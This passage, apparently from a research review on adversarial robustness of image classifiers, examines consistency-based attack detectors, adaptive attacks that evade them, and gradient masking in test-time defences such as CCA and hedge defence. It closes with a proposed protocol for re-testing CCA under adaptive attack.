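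When noise was the only operator, attacked images were more consistent than clean ones at 4/255 and 8/255, similar to the false stability in CLIP. As in CLIP, a mix of structured alterations was better than faint noise at revealing attacks.

### An attacker who penalises instability

Kalita and Singh then let the attacker target the detector. The new attack still raised the loss on the correct class, but it subtracted a penalty for any change in label or confidence under the six operators. They used 20 steps on four of the networks and varied the weight of the penalty:

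| Budget | Weight of penalty | Attacks that changed the label | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With a penalty weight of 5, attacked images looked more consistent than clean ones, so the attacker evaded the detector. But more than 90% of these attacks failed to change the label. An easy way to avoid the penalty is to keep the correct answer and make it more secure.

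The middle setting, 8/255 with a weight of 1, is more worrying for a defender because the attacker still changed 86% of labels and detection was only moderately better than guessing. The detection AUROC covers successful and failed attacks together, so it doesn't show how many images both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Among attacked images, the score still separated wrong from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87, so successful attacks tended to be less stable than failed ones.

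Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this attack, an image can rarely both fool the network and stay stable. They do not claim robustness against stronger attacks. An attacker could, for instance, change the label before adding the penalty.

### Predictions that are stable but wrong

Some wrong predictions are stable even without an attack. The clearest case is OCTMNIST, a dataset of small retinal scans in four classes (normal and three kinds of abnormality). A frozen ResNet-18 classified 62.9% of the test scans correctly but kept its predicted label under 91.3% of the alterations. The 2-degree rotation leaves these 28 × 28 images unchanged, which slightly raises the 91.3% figure. The network correctly classified only 12% of scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and its wrong predictions on these scans were as stable as its other predictions.

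Kalita and Singh summarise such cases by subtracting the average consistency score from the accuracy, which gave a gap of −0.30 for this network. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the retinal scans still had a gap of −0.21, so the ImageNet features, which may suit such scans badly, don't seem to be the only cause.

Part of the cause is that the training and test sets have different class mixes. Drusen made up 8.0% of the training scans and normal eyes 47.2%, while the test set has equal numbers of each class. The network was biased towards common classes, and small changes to the image don't affect that bias. To correct it, Kalita and Singh added to each class score the logarithm of the class's share in the test set divided by its share in training. This raises the drusen score by about 1.8 relative to the normal score. Across 33 OCTMNIST runs, the share of drusen scans recognised rose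 from 14% to 53%, and the average gap shrank from −0.264 to −0.162.

They also created the problem on purpose by removing 98% of the bird and cat images from CIFAR-10's training set. The resulting network recognised only 9% of birds and cats, yet its label stability on them was 82%. No consistency check can catch such errors, because the evidence for the wrong class comes from the network's training and is present in every copy of the image.

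### What stability tracks on ordinary images

*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) measured stability inside the network. Ren, Luo and Li kept the image and the weights fixed, added Gaussian noise to the hidden activations after every layer's non-linear function, and recorded the predicted class over 1,000 runs (100 on ImageNet). An image's escape noise is the smallest noise level at which the original prediction appears in at most half the runs.

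Escape noise mainly reflected how typical an image is. One ordinary picture of a horse kept its label under noise that changed the label of an unusual horse picture to bird or airplane. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, escape noise correlated strongly with the memorization score, which measures how much more often networks label an image correctly when it was in their training set. Images that networks had to memorize lost their labels under much weaker noise. Noise added to the input gave a similar pattern.

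Detectors can therefore raise false alarms, since a rare but genuine image can look as unstable as an attacked one. Image quality can also cause false alarms. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that an instability-based detector almost always flagged heavily compressed but harmless photographs, because JPEG compression left the same signature as an attack.

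Ren and colleagues argue that escape noise isn't just another measure of confidence, because average confidence rose steadily during training while average escape noise hardly changed. But this only compares averages over time. Within one trained network, the images with large margins may still be the ones with high escape noise, as Kalita and Singh's results would suggest. Grouping images by margin, as Kalita and Singh did, would show whether they are, but Ren and colleagues don't report such a test.

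### From outputs to activations

The inequality for class scores has a close counterpart for activations. The last layer is linear, so if the penultimate activations move by $\Delta h$, a flip from class $y$ to class $k$ requires

$$\gamma \le \|W_k - W_y\|_2\,\|\Delta h\|_2,$$

where $W_k$ and $W_y$ are the two classes' rows of weights. In the original five-unit example, the attack moved the activations by 2.23, and the weight difference has length 1.87. The lead could therefore shift by at most 4.17. It actually shifted by 3.3, more than the 2.25 needed. The same movement in units 2 and 5 alone would have changed nothing, because neither class uses them. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) found something similar in systems that search for images. How far a representation moved was not enough to predict failures, and the direction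 mattered too.

The finding that consistency adds nothing on clean images doesn't automatically extend to activations. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 turns 512 activations into ten scores, so the activations can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing the scores. A detector that reads activations can use this movement, which doesn't show up in the outputs. This may be why the movement of the penultimate activations detected PGD images better than the consistency score at every budget. On clean images, however, it was no better than confidence at finding errors.

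That measure is the closest Kalita and Singh come to activation consistency, and it reduces the whole layer to one number. They didn't test whether some activations are more informative than others, or whether the measure works on adversarially trained networks. Their evasion test didn't target the measure either.

Other detectors also use activations inside the network. *AEGIS* (2026) tests altered copies of an input, combining changes in the label with the stability of early and middle layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared clean images with attacked and harmlessly altered versions and measured how much the difference grew from each layer to the next. It grew unusually fast between at least two neighbouring layers for 87.5% of the attacked versions but only 3.6% of the harmless ones.

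A detector has no clean image to compare against, so Yun and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct earlier layers from the last one. Their detector measures how consistent an image's layers are with each other and how much the prediction changes under a few learned alterations. Under Orthogonal-PGD at 8/255, the detector's robust accuracy was 33.70%, compared with 13.80% for BEYOND, but BEYOND did better at a budget of 0.01. When the attack targeted the detector's complete score, robust accuracy was 21% to 23% at a 5% false alarm rate.

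Some attacked images may be stable at every level. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit real patterns in the data from those that exploit flaws in the network. Training on altered copies encourages a network to use patterns that survive the alterations, so according to the paper, attacks built from such patterns should be about as stable as natural images. A detector that relied on those alterations would probably miss these attacks.

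Detectors that rely on activations can still be fooled. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked two detectors that look for unusual activations on CIFAR-10, aiming each attack at the detector's own score. The AUCs fell to 3.03% and 0.55%, so the attacked images nearly always scored as more normal than clean ones. Both detectors read the activations once and don't measure how they change, so a detector that measures this change might be harder to fool.

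## Whether the signal survives an attacker who knows about it

Attackers who take a consistency defence into account usually do well against it. They removed about a third of the gain from averaging features over shifted copies and left the counterattack on CLIP with almost no robustness. They also made attacked images look steadier than clean ones to a detector that checks altered copies, although most of those attacks no longer changed the label. The fourth premise of the case for consistent activations is that an informed attacker can't make evidence for the wrong class look consistent. This is partly true by definition if the search of the neighbourhood is perfect. But CCA takes only ten steps along a single path, so the premise needs to be tested by experiment for that search.

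### Why CCA is hard to attack properly

The obvious adaptive attack is to run PGD on the whole system, including the search. For that, the attacker needs to know how the final loss would change if a colour value in the received image $\tilde{x}$ rose a little. CCA makes this gradient much less useful. Each round of the search uses only the sign of a gradient, and a tiny change to the image almost never flips a sign. The limits of the search also move along with the received image. So for the image $\hat{x}$ that the search returns,

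$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial \tilde{x}} = I$$

almost everywhere, except for colour values that end up at 0 or 1. As far as the gradient is concerned, CCA just adds a fixed pattern to the image. In fact, a slightly larger change can flip a sign, which moves a value 2 levels down instead of 2 levels up, and the later rounds then start from a different image. The loss therefore jumps at places that the gradient gives no warning of.

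In LM-CCA, the search only selects the mask, which is the set of 50 activations to set to zero. Tiny changes to the image almost never change the mask, so the gradient is the same as if the mask were fixed. An attacker who follows the gradient learns how to fool the network under the current mask, but not how to produce a more harmful mask, such as one that deletes unit 1 in the five-unit example.

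Evaluators have standard ways to handle these problems. One is BPDA, although Croce and colleagues warn that its usual substitute, the identity, can work poorly for searches with many rounds. For CCA, the identity gives nearly the same gradient as exact differentiation, so it adds little. Two other methods look more promising: averaging the gradients at the intermediate images of the search, or smoothing out the jumps by averaging gradients over many slightly perturbed copies of the received image. If gradients remain misleading, the attacker can use attacks that need only the predicted label.

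### Earlier defences with masks, mixtures and noise

The k-winners-take-all defence shows how much gradient masking can exaggerate robustness. It keeps the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its designers reported 50.0% accuracy at 8/255, using attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues first tried PGD with 400 steps, which made no steady progress because even tiny changes to the image made the loss jump. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

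That is far worse than adversarial training alone, so the mask weakened a network that would otherwise have been fairly robust. Tramèr and colleagues saw this with several defences. They explain that if the mask also defeats the attack that produces the training images, the network never learns to resist a stronger one. LM-CCA is much milder, since it masks about a tenth of one layer, whereas the tested version of k-winners-take-all removed nine tenths of every layer. But LM-CCA also trains on attacks against a masked network.

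Mixup inference is related to the averaging defences. It blends the received image with 15 other images in a fixed 60 to 40 proportion and averages the class scores of the blends. This raised the network's accuracy under attack from 42.5% to 63.4% when the attacker ignored the defence. The designers' own adaptive attack still left accuracy at about 57%, but it averaged the perturbations from several PGD runs that had each failed. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all the blends at every step. Fifty such steps reduced accuracy to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the network alone.

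They also broke two detectors that rely on stability under noise. One of them rejects an image if noise shrinks the lead of the predicted class too much, and had caught 71.4% of attacks in its designers' tests. For a rival class $i$ and predicted class $y$, its score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{n}\big[f_i(x+n)-f_y(x+n)\big] + \big[f_y(x)-f_i(x)\big],$$

where $n$ is the noise. The first term is large when noise often changes the label, and the second when the classifier is unusually confident. PGD produces overconfident images, while attacks that stop just past the class boundary produce images that noise easily upsets, so the detector catches both.

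To avoid both faults, Tramèr and colleagues searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same class scores as a genuine image of another class. All the attacked images fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

The other detector adds a second test, which counts the steps a new attack needs to change the label. Its designers assumed that no attacked image could be stable under random noise and also lie as close to a class boundary as a clean image does. Tramèr and colleagues found such images on the straight line between a clean image and a confidently misclassified version of it. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% and the detector flagged none of the attacked images.

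These results refute the fourth premise fairly directly for defences that measure stability with random noise. They are weaker evidence about CCA, which uses a gradient search on an adversarially trained network. Matching another image's class scores is hard on such networks, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the first detector would work with an adversarially trained network.

Other defences have also failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors and how Athalye and colleagues got around seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference. It concludes that this cycle of new defences and successful attacks has continued, and that no current defence combines practical robustness, guarantees and the ability to scale.

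### Nine defences that compute at test time

Croce and colleagues ran the most relevant re-test. They chose nine recent defences that run an iterative computation on each received image, either to change the image, as CCA does, or to adjust the network's weights or activations. The attacker knew everything about the defence except its random draws. No single attack worked best on all nine, so they combined existing techniques differently for each. They also tested each base model, the same classifier without the test-time computation. The attacks on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

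| What the defence does | Reported | Re-tested | Base model | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves features towards a stable state | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge defence | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes the image look clean to a detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure shared by altered copies | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
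| Corrects hidden activations (at 2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Makes two altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Repairs the image in one step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

(The 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues' own reproduction. The designers had reported 50%.)

The first five base models, which were already robust, gained nothing from the test-time computation, and four of them lost between 1.0 and 5.5 points. The other four base models started with little or no robustness and gained some, but the best result, 33.7%, is well below what plain adversarial training achieves.

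The defence that makes two altered copies agree is itself a consistency method. It searches near the received image $x$ for a version on which the network's outputs for two alterations $a_1$ and $a_2$ are as similar as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|f(a_1(x+\delta)) - f(a_2(x+\delta))\big\|_2.$$

The defence repeats the search with eleven different limits on $\delta$ and keeps the result with the best agreement. Its reported accuracy of 51.02% was measured against single-step FGSM attacks on the base model. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at the search's intermediate images to steer the whole search towards a wrong label, and accuracy fell to 3.7%. So on most images the attacker could make the search end on a wrong label, whatever agreement it reached.

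Some of the inflated figures came from mistakenly testing defences on mostly clean images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find a successful perturbation. If a researcher attacks a robust base model and feeds the results to the defence, most of the supposed attacks are therefore clean images. The first defence in the table scored 60.9% in such a test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues passed on the strongest perturbation for every image, including perturbations that had not fooled the base model.

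### The anti-adversary layer

The two defences most like CCA also use gradients to search for a better version of the received image. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, run the attacker's procedure backwards. Their anti-adversary layer takes the label $\hat{y}(x)$ that the classifier gives to the received image and looks for the perturbation $\gamma$ that makes the classifier most confident in it:

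$$g(x) = f(x+\gamma), \qquad \gamma = \arg\min_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(x+\zeta),\,\hat{y}(x)\big).$$

If an attack has already changed the label, the layer makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label. Croce and colleagues point out that the layer can't make the classifier more robust, because the final label is the same with or without it, apart from rare numerical errors. However, the layer raises confidence almost everywhere, which makes the loss nearly flat, so attacks that rely on gradients or class scores make little progress.

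Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% accuracy under attack. They also tried attacks that use only the predicted label, and measured 86.0% both with and without the layer. Clean accuracy was 88.0%, so those attacks hardly worked. Croce and colleagues used RayS, a more efficient attack of the same kind, with 10,000 queries per image, and measured 66.6% both with and without the layer. Images made to fool the base model reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

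The same logical objection doesn't apply to CCA, because it lowers the total activation without using the predicted label. It can therefore correct a wrong prediction, as it did for the four images that Ozfatura and colleagues show. But CCA shares the other weakness, because its gradients can mislead an attacker whether or not it corrects any predictions.

### Hedge defence

Hedge defence, from *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021), is closer still. It adds random noise to the received image and then takes 20 PGD steps that raise the sum of the losses for all classes. The search may change each value by up to 8/255, the same limit as in CCA. Wu and colleagues argue that false classes are easier to attack than the true one, so attacking every class at once should mostly weaken the false ones. They also show that the search is equivalent to moving the prediction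 as far as possible from a uniform distribution over the classes.

A short calculation shows what this objective favours. With $K$ classes and probabilities $p_j$, the sum of the losses changes with the score of class $j$ at the rate

$$K p_j - 1.$$

Suppose an attack on a ten-class classifier has left the wrong class with a probability of 60% and the right class with 30%. The search then pushes up the wrong class's score with a weight of 5 and the right class's with a weight of 2. Ignoring the other classes, the right class can catch up only if its score is more sensitive to the pixels than the wrong class's, so an attacker can look for images where the right class's score is not more sensitive.

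Wu and colleagues mostly attacked the base model and gave the resulting images to the defended one, which showed gains of 2 to 4 points. Their adaptive attack did not account for the random start. For the re-test, Croce and colleagues built attacks through a shortened search of five steps, averaged over the random start, and then ran the full defence on the results:

| Base model | Alone | With hedge defence, attack on base model | With hedge defence, worst of both attacks |
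|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet (Gowal and colleagues) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| WideResNet (Carmon and colleagues) | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The last row, for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a gradient search of the same radius, is the best available guide to what might happen to CCA. The defence appeared to add nine points when the attacker ignored it, but only 0.2 points remained when the attack accounted for the search.

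### What is known about the 63.4%

Ozfatura and colleagues tested their methods only with PGD attacks of 20 and 40 steps. With label smoothing of 0.1 for the CCA methods, accuracy under attack was:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20 steps | CIFAR-10, 40 steps | CIFAR-100, 20 steps | CIFAR-100, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.33% | 46.96% | 23.87% | 23.66% |
| LM-CCA | 63.4% | 62.87% | 28.59% | 28.6% |
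| LC-CCA | 56.86% | 56.72% | 28.36% | 28.39% |

The near-equal figures, which the paper presents as further evidence of robustness, show only that the attack had nearly converged on whatever objective it was given. Twenty steps can move a value across its permitted range more than twice, so further steps mostly make small adjustments.

Ozfatura and colleagues do not describe an attack that goes through the counter-adversarial search. If PGD attacked the network with CCA switched off, it may have found nearly the best perturbations for that network, and doubling the steps would hardly change the result. The 63.4% would then be the same kind of figure as those in the middle column of the hedge defence table. If PGD did attack the complete system, its gradient missed the jumps in the search and the mask, so it could have stalled by step 20 and made no further progress by step 40. The original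 tests of k-winners-take-all also used 20 to 40 steps.

Korshunova and colleagues (2021) re-tested a related idea in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, presented at the same workshop as Ozfatura and colleagues' paper. They studied networks that learn to pass on as little information about the image as possible while still predicting the label. This was not a strong defence by itself under a wide range of attacks, and they concluded that misleading gradients had probably inflated the earlier results.

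Nobody appears to have published such a re-test of CCA. CCA is not among the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested or the 14 others they list. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) cites the method's "substantial robustness gains" against PGD without re-testing them.

The 63.4% result has therefore not been refuted, but it has not been tested under adaptive attack either. Judging by similar defences, much of the 16-point gain would probably disappear. The result could even fall below that of plain adversarial training. A network trained with oracle masks scored 44.66% when tested without masks, and an attacker who controls the mask might do more harm than removing it would. However, LM-CCA trains the network to classify from masked activations, whereas hedge defence and the anti-adversary layer are applied to networks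 that are already trained. That training could make LM-CCA substantially better or worse than those defences at resisting adaptive attack.

### A test that would settle it

Croce and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of attack, including some that need no gradients, and checking that an attack designed for the defence does better than one that ignores it. For CCA, a sufficient test would have four parts:

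1. **Transfer from the base model.** Attack the same trained network with CCA switched off, then give CCA every perturbed image, including those that failed to fool the network. This takes little computation and may already remove part of the gain.
2. **Gradients through the search.** Attack the complete system, averaging gradients over the intermediate images and over small perturbations of the received image. Use several losses and restarts, and hundreds of steps. For LM-CCA, also try a smooth substitute for the mask, so that the attack can influence which activations it removes.
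3. **A label-only attack.** Run RayS or a similar attack on the complete system. Flat or misleading gradients can't stop it, although it may need many queries.
4. **A fair comparison.** Run equally strong attacks on the network without CCA, on a plain adversarially trained network with the same label smoothing, and on a defence that uses as much computation as CCA.

An image should count as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails. A thousand test images would be enough for a first answer, because at around 50% accuracy the margin of error is about three points either way, and a real gain of 16 points would be easy to see.

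The comparison at equal computation matters because CCA is slow. Hedge defence's 20 steps take 46 times as long as an ordinary prediction, so CCA's ten steps should take roughly 23 times as long. A defender could use that computation to run a larger network instead. The first WideResNet in the hedge defence table needs roughly ten times the computation of a ResNet-18 and reached 63.0% under strong attacks without hedge defence, though it was trained with extra data. Even if LM-CCA kept its full 63.4%, it would be 0.4 points ahead of that network.

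A standard suite such as AutoAttack would not replace this test. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao et al., 2021) describes a program that searches for a suitable combination of attack components for each defence. On 10 of 23 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial images than AutoAttack. Such a program could help with the second part, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand for the specific defence.

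### Reasons to keep trying

Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing but still consider defences that adapt at test time promising. An adversarially trained network has to treat every image the same way, and its robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images. A defence that examines each image could in principle correct only the attacked ones, and the nine failures do not rule this out.

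Some evidence also suggests that defences that process the image at test time can survive a serious attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) used strong adaptive attacks to test defences that compress and then reconstruct an image before classifying it. The attacks broke the defences with unrealistic reconstructions, but those with realistic ones were much harder to defeat, and the analysis found that misleading gradients were not the reason. A realistic reconstruction has to resemble natural images, which restricts what an attack can pass through it. CCA lacks this restriction because it accepts any nearby image with less total activation.

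Croce and colleagues also suggest that a defender's extra computation could become an advantage if it forced even more computation on the attacker. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) design a defense to do this in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*. They train a purifier, a network that cleans the image, to push the image beyond its original state and further from the class boundary. They also add slow generative steps that an adaptive attack has to work through. With the purifier alone, accuracy was 86.10% under PGD attacks that ignored it and 56.34% under BPDA, which takes it into account. This is the usual gap between the two kinds of attack, although the two tests used different classifiers.

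For CCA, the argument that an attack would take too much computation is weak. Attacking through the search multiplies the attacker's computation by about the same factor as the defender's, and the defender has to run the search on every incoming image, while the attacker runs it only for images worth attacking.
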